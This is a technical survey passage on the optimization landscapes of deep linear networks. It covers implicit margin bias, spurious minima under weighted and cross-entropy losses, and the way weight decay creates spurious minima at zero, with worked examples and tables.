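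Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that gradient flow drives the loss to 0 for networks of any depth with one output, which are always wide. They assume separable data and a loss that decreases strictly to 0, such as the logistic loss. The starting weights must not be a critical point, and their loss must be at most f(0). The last condition excludes starts like w = −v, but also some that would succeed, such as (2, −1), where the loss starts above log 2 but still tends to 0 because v + w is positive.

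Ji and Telgarsky note that general theorems about avoiding strict saddles are not enough here, because those theorems assume that the weights converge. The new proof first shows that the weights cannot stay bounded. If they did, ∇f(A) would stay away from zero, because moving A in a separating direction always lowers the loss. The gradient for W_1 could then become small only if W_L ... W_2 did, which would bring A close to zero and the loss close to f(0). But the loss has already dropped below f(0), so the gradient would never become small and the loss would eventually turn negative, which is impossible.

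By the conservation law for gradient flow, all layers then grow together. The law keeps the difference between W_(L−1)W_(L−1)ᵀ and W_LᵀW_L constant. Since W_L is a single row, W_LᵀW_L has rank 1, so only one singular value of W_(L−1) can grow without limit. The same argument applies to each earlier layer. In the limit, every layer is close, relative to its norm, to a matrix of rank 1 whose output direction matches the input direction of the next layer. This alignment makes the product of the layers grow too, and the loss tends to 0.

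Ji and Telgarsky prove the same result for gradient descent with steps that shrink as the weights grow. With the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, a step size of 1/(2.5·L²·R^(2L−2)) suffices, where R is slightly larger than the size of the largest layer. With L = 3 layers and R = 10, this is about 4·10⁻⁶.

### The direction of growth

Many classifiers can separate the same data, but they differ in their margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that a single layer trained with the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin. The direction converges much more slowly than the loss, at a rate only logarithmic in the loss's rate.

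For example, let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with the label "yes". The direction with the largest margin is (2, 1), because both examples are then equally far from the boundary. Under the exponential loss e^(−a), which behaves like the logistic loss for large a, gradient flow from zero gives the two weights the values

log(1 + t)  and  ½ log(1 + 4t)

at time t. Their ratio tends to 2, but at t = 10⁶ it is 1.82, and the direction is still 2.3 degrees off. By t = 10¹², the loss is another million times lower, but the error in the direction has only halved, to 1.1 degrees.

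Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow change helps explain why continued training can be useful after the network classifies every training example correctly. The classifier can still improve when the training loss is tiny, and even while the loss on new data rises.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that under the logistic and exponential losses, the end-to-end matrix of a deep linear network converges to the direction with the largest margin, just as a single layer does. This holds for almost all separable datasets in which the examples nearest the boundary span the input space. They also trained AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, and found a weaker form of the alignment in its last three layers.

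The result depends on how fast the loss approaches zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of 1/a. The paper also shows that the result fails for losses that fall more slowly. With the same two examples and a loss that equals 1/a for large a, the ratio of the two weights in a single layer tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, instead of 2. The trained layer still classifies both examples correctly, but with a smaller margin than the data allow.

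## A narrow hidden layer with other convex losses

A bottleneck network has no spurious local minima under squared error, and a wide network has none under any differentiable convex loss. Neither result covers a bottleneck network with a different convex loss. Such a network can have spurious local minima even if the loss is a squared error that weights some entries of the end-to-end matrix slightly more than others.

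### Pure critical points

Trager and colleagues distinguish between critical points that come from the set of attainable matrices and those that come from factorizing these matrices into layers. They call a critical point of F *pure* if its end-to-end matrix A is a critical point of f on the attainable set, and *spurious* otherwise.

In a network with smallest width r, a matrix A of rank r is a critical point of f on the attainable set if

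Aᵀ ∇f(A) = 0  and  ∇f(A) Aᵀ = 0.

Under these conditions, f has zero slope in every direction A can move without changing rank. The conditions involve only A, so if one factorization of A is a pure critical point, all of them are. If a critical point is not pure, changing the weights while keeping A fixed can give a point that is not critical. This happens at W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0) when the target is the identity matrix.

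Under this definition, even global minima count as "spurious" if the best end-to-end matrix has rank below r. This is because pure critical points must lie where the attainable set is smooth, and the attainable set of a bottleneck network is not smooth at matrices of rank below r.

Trager and colleagues prove that under a smooth convex loss, every spurious local minimum is pure and its end-to-end matrix A has rank exactly r. They adapt Zhang's argument for several layers. If A has rank below r and ∇f(A) is not zero, arbitrarily small changes to the layers on one side of a narrowest layer leave A unchanged but make the gradient with respect to the weights nonzero, so the original weights were a saddle.

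If A has rank r, it is a local minimum of f on the attainable set, because small changes to the weights produce every nearby matrix of rank r. F therefore has a spurious local minimum exactly when f has one among the matrices of rank at most r. The number of layers and the other hidden widths don't affect this.

Changing how the weights produce A does not help either, as long as the set of attainable matrices stays the same. Trager and colleagues study a variant that divides every layer except the last by its norm. It has the same critical end-to-end matrices as the ordinary network, except for some that arise only when a hidden layer is zero.

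### Unequal weights on the entries

The smallest bottleneck network has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. Write its end-to-end matrix as

```
A = [ p  x ]
    [ y  q ]
```

and let the target be diag(1, 0.9), with weight α on the two off-diagonal entries:

f(A) = (p − 1)² + (q − 0.9)² + α(x² + y²).

This loss is convex and smooth for every positive α, and α = 1 gives plain squared error. The matrix A has rank at most 1, so pq = xy. The network can fit one diagonal entry exactly by setting the other to zero. The matrix diag(1, 0) has loss 0.81, and diag(0, 0.9) has loss 1.

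Near diag(0, 0.9), q is not zero, so p = xy/q. Substituting this into the loss and keeping terms up to second order gives

1 + (q − 0.9)² + α(x² + y²) − (2/0.9)xy.

To start fitting the top left entry, the network has to make both off-diagonal entries nonzero. The benefit is proportional to xy, and the cost is α(x² + y²). The best ratio of benefit to cost is at x = y = t, where the loss changes by

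2(α − 1/0.9)t².

At α = 1 this is about −0.22t², so diag(0, 0.9) is a saddle. When α exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11, every small change that keeps the rank at 1 raises the loss, so diag(0, 0.9) is a local minimum. It is spurious because diag(1, 0) still has a lower loss, 0.81. For every α ≥ 1, diag(1, 0) is the best attainable matrix, because no rank-1 matrix has a loss below 0.81 at α = 1 and increasing α cannot lower the loss of any matrix.

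At α = 1/0.9, the point is still a saddle, but a non-strict one. The loss falls only at fourth order in t, when q decreases slightly as x and y grow. Networks with a single hidden layer never have non-strict saddles under plain squared error.

For α above 1/0.9, a barrier separates the two minima. The lowest crossing is at

p = (0.9α − 1)/(α² − 1),  q = (α − 0.9)/(α² − 1),  x = y = √(pq),

or at the same matrix with both off-diagonal signs flipped.

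| α | Type of diag(0, 0.9) | Loss at the lowest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strict saddle | no barrier |
| 1/0.9 | non-strict saddle | no barrier |
| 1.2 | spurious local minimum | 1.01 |
| 2 | spurious local minimum | 1.21 |
| 10 | spurious local minimum | 1.65 |

The bad minimum therefore lies in a spurious valley. The loss has to rise somewhere along every path from it to diag(1, 0), whereas in the earlier example of a loss with a kink, the weights could leave the bad minimum along a path of constant loss. With α = 2, gradient flow that starts in the spurious valley with a loss below 1.21 can never leave it, because gradient flow does not increase the loss.

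A second hidden unit makes the network wide and removes the bad minimum. At W_2 = diag(0, 1) and W_1 = diag(0, 0.9), raising both top left entries to t changes the end-to-end matrix to diag(t², 0.9) and the loss to (1 − t²)². The starting point, t = 0, is therefore a strict saddle for every α.

### Circles, ellipses and plain squared error

The comparison with a circle and an ellipse, introduced for squared error, also explains why unequal weights matter. The distance from a point to a curve can have a different number of local minima depending on where the point is. For the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1, the distance has two local minima if the point is inside a four-pointed star called the caustic, with tips at (±1.5, 0) and (0, ±3), and one if the point is outside it.

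The star shrinks as the ellipse becomes rounder, and for a circle it is just the centre. For a circle stretched by 10% in the x-direction, the star's tips are at about (±0.19, 0) and (0, ±0.21).

Unequal weights on the entries of a matrix have a similar effect to the stretching. If the target is diag(1, e) with e > 0, the same calculation gives two separate local minima, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, e), when e lies strictly between 1/α and α. This range is ½ to 2 for α = 2 and about 0.99 to 1.01 for α = 1.01. Under plain squared error, it shrinks to the point e = 1, where the two singular values are equal and every local minimum is global.

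For matrices of any size, Trager and colleagues show that the caustic of plain squared error consists of the targets with repeated singular values. Making two singular values equal takes two conditions, so this set cannot divide the space of targets into regions, just as a single point cannot divide a plane. All other targets have the same number of critical points and exactly one best matrix. After almost any linear change of coordinates on the matrix entries, the caustic divides the space, and the number of local minima changes between regions.

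Multiplying A by a fixed invertible matrix on the left or right preserves its rank, so it maps the attainable set to itself. The training inputs therefore cannot create bad minima under squared error, because they only multiply A on the right. Giving some outputs or some inputs more weight cannot create them either, for the same reason. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) describes the corresponding rule for weights on single entries. If the weight of entry (i, j) is a product s_i t_j, rescaling the rows and columns reduces the problem to the unweighted one. In the example, the weights 1, α, α and 1 have this form only when α = 1.

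Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, study bottleneck networks whose output should not change when a given transformation, such as a rotation, acts on the input. This condition is AG = 0 for a fixed matrix G. They prove that under squared error, every critical point except the global optimum is a saddle, whether the network must satisfy the condition exactly or the loss includes a penalty λ‖AG‖² for violating it. The penalty has the same form as squared error on extra training examples whose inputs are the columns of √λ·G and whose targets are zero, so it only changes the factor on the right of A.

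Squared error no longer gives this protection when the network is not linear in its inputs. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* covers networks that square the output of each hidden unit, so that a symmetric matrix of limited rank determines the network's function. The input distribution determines how heavily the loss weights each entry of this matrix. With normally distributed inputs, a version of the classification by singular components still holds. Other distributions generally lead to exponentially more critical points, so results for normally distributed data can be too optimistic.

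The absence of spurious local minima under squared error also depends on working with matrices. A matrix is a tensor, or array, with two indices. Furman and colleagues point out that for tensors with three or more indices, finding the closest rank-1 tensor has spurious local minima for generic targets, even under squared error.

### Two thousand random losses

Trager and colleagues tested how often bad minima occur when the loss is a random quadratic function. They used 3-by-3 matrices of rank at most 1, which correspond to networks with three inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs. In each of 2,000 trials, they drew a random target matrix and a random linear transformation of a matrix's nine entries, both with integer coefficients from −10 to 10. The loss was the squared length of the transformed difference between A and the target. They then computed all critical points of rank 1.

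| Local minima | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 30% |
| 2 | 1,005 | 50% |
| 3 | 365 | 18% |
| 4 | 33 | 2% |

Plain squared error gives three critical points and one local minimum for almost every target. Only 476 of the random losses had the same counts, and the others had between 5 and 13 critical points. Over the complex numbers, the equations for the critical points had 39 solutions in every trial, but most of these were not real matrices.

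All these losses are convex, so a network with three hidden units would have no spurious local minima under any of them. The trials show that bad minima are common among quadratic losses, but they don't show that bad minima are common in training. A random transformation mixes all nine entries, which makes the loss very different from squared error with realistic weights. The experiment also counts minima without measuring how many starting points lead to each one.

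### Weighted approximation and matrix completion

Losses with unequal weights are common in statistics. If some entries of a data matrix are noisier than others, a natural method is weighted low-rank approximation, which weights each squared error by the inverse of the entry's variance and looks for the best matrix of limited rank. Training a two-layer linear network with a bottleneck on this loss amounts to the same problem if the inputs are the columns of the identity matrix.

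The 2010 paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. With equal weights, the singular value decomposition solves it directly. *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) notes that local minima appear especially when the weights are very unequal.

Matrix completion is the case where every weight is 0 or 1. The standard example is a table of film ratings in which most entries are missing. Known ratings have weight 1 and missing ones have weight 0. Assuming that the table has low rank makes it possible to fill in the missing ratings.

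In the 2-by-2 example, α = 0 means the off-diagonal entries are missing. The network then reaches loss 0 with p = 1, q = 0.9 and any x and y whose product is 0.9. For example, it could fill the missing entries with 1 and 0.9, with −1 and −0.9, or with 100 and 0.009. These matrices give different predictions, so this freedom is in addition to the rescaling symmetry.

Missing entries can also leave the problem without a minimum. Suppose that the top left entry is 0, both off-diagonal entries are 1 and the bottom right entry is missing. For any small positive ε, the matrix

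```
[ ε   1  ]
[ 1  1/ε ]
```

has rank 1 and loss ε². The loss can therefore come as close to 0 as desired, but it can never be 0, because p = 0 would force x or y to be 0. The weights grow without limit, as they do under the logistic loss on separable data. The 2025 paper shows that if all weights are positive, a minimum always exists.

Alternating minimization, a common method for weighted problems, fixes one layer and solves for the other, as Baldi and Hornik proposed for squared error. *Recovery guarantee of weighted low-rank approximation via alternating minimization* (2016) gives the first proof that this method recovers a hidden low-rank matrix from noisy entries with general weights. The proof needs assumptions about the matrix and the weights. Without any such assumptions, the problem is NP-hard even when the hidden matrix has rank 1.

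### Losses close to squared error

If the network can fit the target exactly, the loss has to differ more from squared error before bad minima appear. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Global Optimality in Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, prove a guarantee for two-layer networks under two conditions:

- the largest curvature of f is at most 1.5 times its smallest curvature, compared over low-rank matrices and directions,
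- ∇f is zero at some matrix of rank at most r.

Under these conditions, the training objective has no spurious local minima and all its saddles are strict. Their theorem is for an objective with an added penalty that pushes the two layers towards balance. In their experiments, training also worked without the penalty.

For a smooth convex f, the result on pure critical points shows that the penalty is not needed to rule out bad minima. Suppose F, the objective without the penalty, had a spurious local minimum. Its end-to-end matrix A would be a local minimum of f on the attainable set, so every factorization of A would be a local minimum of F. The penalty reaches its minimum, zero, at a balanced factorization, so the penalized objective would also have a spurious local minimum there, which contradicts the theorem. Since the existence of bad minima does not depend on depth, the same holds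 for deeper networks.

The result can fail without the condition on ∇f. With target diag(1, 0.9) and α = 1.2, the largest curvature is only 1.2 times the smallest, but the target has rank 2 and the network has a spurious local minimum.

Zhu and colleagues also give an example with a target that the network can fit. All four entries of the target are 1, and the two diagonal entries have weight w while the others have weight 1. They use the same weights in both layers and find a spurious local minimum once w exceeds 3. The threshold is the same when the layers are independent. For w = 4, the bad minimum is

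```
[  0.6  -0.6 ]
[ -0.6   0.6 ]
```

with a loss of 6.4, although the network can reach 0. The large weights keep the diagonal entries positive, and since pq = xy, the off-diagonal entries must have the same sign. They can both be negative. To make them positive, the network would have to bring one of the diagonal entries to zero, where errors are expensive.

The guarantee also covers matrix sensing, where each observation is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. It holds if, for every matrix of rank at most 4r, the sum of the squared observations is within 20% of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio of curvatures is then at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. An earlier result required the two sums to agree within 1%.

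### Cross-entropy with a bottleneck

Classifiers often have a linear bottleneck before a cross-entropy loss. For example, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of features, so the matrix of scores has limited rank. Statisticians call the linear version reduced-rank multinomial logistic regression.

Much of the work on this setting concerns what the network can represent. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states that with D features, the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1, which can keep a model from matching the true distribution. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) points out that some classes may be impossible to predict. For example, with one feature h and three classes whose scores are h, 2h and 3h, the class with score 2h never has the highest score. Two features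 are enough to avoid this, because the weight vectors of all classes can lie on a circle. The 2026 paper accordingly finds that limited rank need not restrict which token scores highest, and instead looks for harm to training.

Less is known about local minima. Wendin and Altafini note that bottlenecks can introduce local minima when the loss is not quadratic. They also note that the studies of training dynamics under general convex losses do not treat cross-entropy explicitly. Two papers prove that there are no spurious local minima when a classifier's features are free variables and the objective includes weight decay. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) assumes more features than classes, and *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) assumes as many features as classes. Neither result covers a bottleneck, which has fewer features than classes.

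Zhu and colleagues come closer with the logistic loss. Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so uncertain predictions act like entries with a higher weight than confident ones. If all scores stay between −1.3 and 1.3, which keeps the probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, the curvature varies by a factor of less than 1.5. However, their theorem also requires a matrix where ∇f is zero. If every entry of the matrix has one yes-or-no label, no such matrix exists, because higher confidence in the correct label always lowers the loss.

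A small dataset is enough to show that cross-entropy can create a bad minimum. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and three classes, and nine training examples for each of two inputs:

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Let W_1 be the row (0, 1) and W_2 the column (log 4, log 4, 0). The network then predicts the exact class frequencies for the input (0, 1) and gives each class probability ⅓ for the input (1, 0). The average loss is about 1.032. With W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (log 5, 0, log 3), it predicts the exact frequencies for (1, 0) instead, and the loss is about 1.018.

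The weights with the higher loss are a local minimum. To improve the predictions for (1, 0), the network has to respond to this input and also distinguish class 1 from class 2. Change W_1 to (ε, 1) and W_2 to (log 4 + s, log 4 − s, 0). To second order, the average loss changes by

0.107ε² − 0.222εs + 0.222s².

The middle term is the reduction in loss for the input (1, 0). The ε² term arises because the predictions for this input also shift toward classes 1 and 2 and away from class 3, which is right only for the other input. The s² term is the increase in loss from worse predictions for (0, 1). Even with the best choice, s = ε/2, the loss rises by about 0.051ε². Every other small change either raises the loss or leaves the predictions unchanged because it only rescales the layers or adds the same constant to all three scores.

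This minimum is pure, so an algorithm that works directly with matrices of fixed rank can also get stuck there. *Inversion-Free Natural Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) fits reduced-rank multinomial regression with such algorithms. These algorithms remove the redundancy of the factorization but still search the same non-convex set. Adding a second hidden unit removes the bad minimum, because the network is then wide.

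## Squared error with weight decay

Weight decay is one of the most common additions to a training loss. With squared error, the identity matrix as training inputs and a target matrix Y, it gives the objective

F = ‖W_L ... W_1 − Y‖² + λ(‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²),

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Dropping the usual factor ½ doubles the curvature that comes from the squared error.) F now depends on the size of each layer as well as on the end-to-end matrix, so the earlier theorems no longer apply. Two-layer networks still have no spurious local minima. Deeper networks always have a local minimum at zero weights, and it is spurious unless λ is so large that zero is the best choice.

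### The symmetry that survives

At v = w = 1, doubling v and halving w keeps the product at 1 but raises the sum of squares from 2 to 4.25. Most rescalings also change the penalty. The exceptions are rescalings by an orthogonal matrix G (GᵀG = I), which is a rotation or reflection. Because G preserves the length of every vector, GW_k and W_(k+1)G⁻¹ have the same sums of squared entries as W_k and W_(k+1). For a hidden layer of width d, the set of invertible matrices has dimension d², while the orthogonal subset has dimension only d(d − 1)/2.

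With one hidden unit, only G = 1 and G = −1 remain, and the continuous families break up into points. *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks* (Mehta, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two inputs, one hidden unit, two outputs and five training examples. Without weight decay, its critical points are the origin, a curve of saddles and a curve of global minima. With λ = 0.01, its only critical points are two global minima and three saddles.

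With two hidden units, a continuous family of minima can remain even with weight decay. In another of their examples, the rows of W_1 are a(1, 1) and b(1, 1), and any a and b with a² + b² ≈ 0.319 give a minimum when λ = 1. The pairs (a, b) form a circle, and rotating the hidden layer moves the network around it.

Giving each weight its own penalty coefficient breaks the rotations as well. Mehta and colleagues prove that if these coefficients are random, then with probability one every critical point without zero weights is isolated and has an invertible Hessian. But such a penalty can create spurious minima even with one hidden layer, where an equal penalty on all weights never does. In a 3-2-3 network with five training examples, they found local minima with losses of 7.137 and 7.168. Their method starts from polynomial equations with known solutions and gradually deforms them into the gradient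 equations, which yields every isolated critical point.

### Balanced layers

Among all weights that compute the same matrix, the balanced ones have the smallest penalty. For two weights with product x > 0,

v² + w² = (v − w)² + 2x,

which is smallest when v = w. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, prove the matrix version for square layers and an invertible end-to-end matrix. The factorizations with the smallest sum of squares are exactly the balanced ones, and rotations and reflections of the hidden layers turn any of them into any other.

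In fact, every critical point of F is balanced, including the saddles. Weight decay adds 2λW_k to the gradient for layer k. Combine the gradients of neighbouring layers as in the proof of the conservation law, and the terms that come from the loss cancel. Both gradients are zero at a critical point, which leaves

2λ(W_kW_kᵀ − W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1)) = 0.

The argument works for every differentiable outer loss.

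Under gradient flow, the same cancellation makes the imbalance shrink by the factor e^(−4λt), whereas without weight decay it stays constant. With a target of 1, λ = 0.01 and a start at (v, w) = (2, 0), the weights first move close to the hyperbola vw = 1, with v much larger than w. They then drift slowly along it towards (0.995, 0.995), and v² − w² falls from 4 to 0.1 by t ≈ 92. Lindsey and Menon study this drift on its own, as a flow that lowers the sum of squares while the end-to-end matrix stays fixed, and the imbalance also decays exponentially in that flow.

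### Two layers

For two weights and a target y > 0, completing the square gives

(vw − y)² + λ(v² + w²) = (vw − (y − λ))² + λ(v − w)² + 2λy − λ².

If λ < y, both squares on the right are zero at v = w = √(y − λ) and at v = w = −√(y − λ). These are the two global minima, one for each branch of the hyperbola of minima without weight decay. With y = 1 and λ = 0.1, they are (0.949, 0.949) and (−0.949, −0.949), and both have product 0.9 and loss 0.19.

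The Hessian at either minimum has eigenvalues 4(y − λ) and 4λ. The second corresponds to the direction that was flat without weight decay, so the second-derivative test can now confirm the minimum. At the origin, the eigenvalues are 2(λ + y) and 2(λ − y), so the origin is a strict saddle. As λ rises towards y, the two minima approach the origin and merge with it. Once λ reaches y, the origin is the only critical point and the global minimum.

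The same is true of matrices. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier proof that every critical point of the two-layer problem is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. To see why, suppose the network omits a singular value y of the target that is larger than λ. If it has a spare hidden unit, raising that unit's incoming and outgoing weights to a small t in the right directions changes the loss by −2(y − λ)t² + t⁴, which is negative. If it has no spare unit but keeps a smaller singular value, rotating the weights from the smaller value's singular vectors toward the larger value's lowers the loss, as it does without weight decay.

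At a global minimum of a wide two-layer network, each singular value y of the target becomes y − λ, or zero if λ is larger. For Y = diag(2, 1) and λ = 0.1, the end-to-end matrix is diag(1.9, 0.9), and with two hidden units the minima are

W_1 = G · diag(√1.9, √0.9),  W_2 = diag(√1.9, √0.9) · Gᵀ

for any orthogonal G. They form two circles, one for rotations and one for reflections. Without weight decay, the set of minima has dimension four.

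In a linear autoencoder, weight decay also makes the principal directions visible in the weights, as Kunin and colleagues showed. Take the earlier autoencoder with XXᵀ = diag(4, 2, 1) and two hidden units, and let λ = 0.2. At every global minimum,

W_2W_2ᵀ = diag(0.95, 0.9, 0).

The eigenvectors of W_2W_2ᵀ with nonzero eigenvalues are the top two principal directions, which can be told apart because their eigenvalues differ. Individual hidden units can still carry mixtures of the two components, because rotating the hidden layer does not change W_2W_2ᵀ.

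### Three weights

With a third weight, the objective for a target of 1 is

F(u, v, w) = (uvw − 1)² + λ(u² + v² + w²).

All three weights have the same size x at a critical point, because critical points are balanced. Multiplying the derivative with respect to u by u/2 gives uvw(uvw − 1) + λu² = 0, so the product cannot be negative and must equal x³. The loss at a critical point is therefore

g(x) = (x³ − 1)² + 3λx²,

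with derivative

g′(x) = 6x(x⁴ − x + λ).

At λ = 0.1, this derivative is zero at x = 0, x ≈ 0.100 and x ≈ 0.964, where the loss is 1, 1.001 and 0.290 respectively. The origin is a spurious local minimum, x ≈ 0.100 is a strict saddle, and x ≈ 0.964 is the global minimum.

The origin is a local minimum for every λ > 0. The product uvw has no second-order terms there, so the Hessian comes entirely from the penalty and equals 2λ times the identity matrix. With two weights, the product has a second-order term that outweighs the penalty when λ is small.

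The basin around the origin is shallow when λ is small. The barrier lies near x = λ, and its height above the origin is only about λ³. As λ grows, the basin deepens and the other minimum rises.

| λ | Product at the nonzero minimum | Loss there | Loss at the origin | Loss at the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.290 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.654 | 0.798 | 1 | 1.028 |
| 0.397 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.067 |
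| 0.45 | 0.377 | 1.093 | 1 | 1.104 |
| 0.472 | 0.250 | 1.125 | 1 | 1.125 |

The global minimum switches between the origin and the nonzero minimum where g(x) = 1. A nonzero critical point satisfies λ = x − x⁴, and substituting this into g(x) = 1 gives x³ = 2x⁶, so the product x³ is ½ and λ = 2^(−4/3) ≈ 0.397. Above this value, the origin is the global minimum and the nonzero minimum is spurious.

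The nonzero minimum disappears when λ exceeds the maximum of x − x⁴, which is ¾ · 4^(−1/3) ≈ 0.472 and occurs at x³ = ¼. When λ equals this value, the minimum and the barrier merge into a non-strict saddle. For larger λ, the origin is the only critical point.

When the weight decay coefficient is below 0.397, there are four global minima. In one, u, v and w are all positive, and in each of the other three, two of them are negative. Without weight decay, the global minima form the surface uvw = 1, which has one sheet for each of these four sign patterns. Weight decay below 0.397 leaves a single global minimum on or near each sheet.

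All four minima are equally sharp. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the Hessian at the global minima for a product of any number of single weights. With L weights of size x > 0, the Hessian has L − 1 eigenvalues equal to 4λ and one equal to 2Lx^(2L−2) + 4λ − 2Lλ. For λ = 0.1 and L = 3, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.4 and about 4.98. As λ tends to zero, the largest eigenvalue tends to that of the flattest minima without weight decay. For matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove only a lower bound on the sum of the eigenvalues, and it is an open question whether any minimum attains that bound.

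### How depth changes the penalty

The difference between two and three layers becomes clearer when the penalty is written in terms of the end-to-end matrix. If balanced layers multiply to A, each layer has the singular values σ_i^(1/L), where the σ_i are those of A. The smallest possible penalty for A is therefore

Lλ(σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + ...).

With two layers, this penalty is 2λ times the sum of the singular values, which is a convex function of A. Training a wide two-layer network is then equivalent to a convex problem. With three or more layers, the exponent is below 1, so the penalty is no longer convex and has infinite slope at σ_i = 0. Raising a singular value slightly above zero reduces the squared error in proportion to the increase, but the penalty grows faster, so the loss goes up at first.

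The formulas for three weights extend to L weights with target 1:

| Layers | λ at which zero becomes the global minimum | Product just before the switch | λ at which the nonzero minimum disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 1/2 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 2/3 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 8/9 | 0.290 |

In a two-layer network, the best product of the weights shrinks gradually to zero as the weight decay λ increases. In a deeper network, it jumps to zero, and each added layer brings the value it jumps from closer to the target.

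For a target y, both thresholds are y^(2−2/L) times those in the table, so weak signals vanish first as λ increases. At λ = 0.1, a wide two-layer network reduces singular values of 2, 1 and 0.3 to 1.9, 0.9 and 0.2, while a wide three-layer network reduces them to 1.92, 0.90 and 0. Kamber and Parhi note that the nonconvex penalties usually recover low-rank matrices better than the convex one, although they are harder to minimize.

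They also prove that, in a wide network, the best end-to-end matrix A is unique for almost every target Y. For given singular values of A, the distance to Y is smallest when A and Y have the same singular vectors. The problem then splits into one scalar problem for each singular value y of Y. Each has a single solution unless y lies exactly at the threshold where zero and a nonzero value are both optimal, which happens only for a set of targets of measure zero. For all other targets, the norm ‖W_k‖ of each layer is also the same at every global minimum.

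The best end-to-end matrix is zero once λ exceeds the threshold for the largest singular value. Kamber and Parhi checked this with gradient descent on random targets, using three layers for a 25-by-30 matrix and four for a 50-by-50 one. The trained matrices collapsed to zero when λ passed the predicted threshold. Because the landscape has spurious minima, they searched extensively over training settings at each λ. The experiment therefore tests where the global minimum lies rather than how easily gradient descent finds it.

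### Every critical point

Chen and colleagues classify all the critical points for any widths and any target. Each critical point keeps some of the singular values of Y, at most as many as the smallest width, and drops the others. For each singular value y that it keeps, every layer has a singular value x > 0 that satisfies

x^(2L−1) − yx^(L−1) + λx = 0.

For L = 3 and y = 1, this equation is x⁴ − x + λ = 0 from the three-weight example, multiplied by x. With three or more layers, the equation has two positive solutions when λ is below the value at which the nonzero minimum disappears, one at that value, and none above it. If the layers have different penalty coefficients, the geometric mean of the coefficients replaces λ, and the singular values of layer k scale as 1/√λ_k.

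With three or more layers, a critical point is

- a strict saddle if it uses the smaller solution for any singular value, or drops a singular value larger than one it keeps,
- a local minimum if it keeps only the largest singular values, or none, and uses the larger solution for each,
- a non-strict saddle if it keeps only the largest singular values and at least one of them has a single positive solution, while the others use the larger one.

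Let r be the smallest width. A local minimum is global if x minimizes the scalar problem for each of the r largest singular values, where x = 0 for any singular value that the local minimum leaves out. Smaller singular values do not affect this condition, because the product of the weight matrices has rank at most r. All other local minima are spurious.

The earlier example with Y = diag(2, 1), now with three layers of two units each and λ = 0.1, has local minima that keep zero, one or both singular values of Y.

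| Kept singular values | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 | spurious local minimum |
| 1 | diag(0, 0.90) | 4.29 | strict saddle |
| 2 | diag(1.92, 0) | 1.47 | spurious local minimum |
| 2 and 1 | diag(1.92, 0.90) | 0.76 | global minimum |

Without weight decay, the balanced weights that compute 0 and diag(2, 0) are non-strict saddles, where the loss falls only at third order. Weight decay adds a positive second-order term, which turns these saddles into local minima. It also removes the non-strict saddles, except at the values of λ where the two positive solutions coincide. Away from those values, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, according to Chen and colleagues, but the minimum can be spurious.

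The classification requires squared error and inputs with XXᵀ = I, but the minimum at zero requires neither. With three or more layers, small weights of size ε produce an end-to-end matrix of order at most ε³, so they change any differentiable outer loss by at most order ε³, while the penalty grows like ε². Zero is therefore an isolated local minimum for cross-entropy as well as squared error.

### Getting stuck at zero

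Three years before the full classification, Ziyin, Li and Meng proved in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) that weight decay makes zero a local minimum in networks with two or more hidden layers. Their theorem covers networks with a single output, squared error and arbitrary data, and it allows random noise in the hidden units, as in dropout training. With one hidden layer, zero is the global minimum when the average of input times desired output has length at most √(λ_1λ_2), where λ_1 and λ_2 are the penalty coefficients of the two layers, and a saddle otherwise. For one input fixed at 1 and equal coefficients, this is the condition y ≤ λ from the two-weight example.

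Whether training reaches the minimum at zero depends on where the weights start. In a chain of L weights with target 1, if all the weights equal x, the barrier between zero and the global minimum is near x = λ^(1/(L−2)). At λ = 0.01, this is 0.01 for three weights and about 0.56 for ten. Ten equal positive weights that start below about 0.56 therefore go to zero under gradient flow, even though the global minimum fits the target closely.

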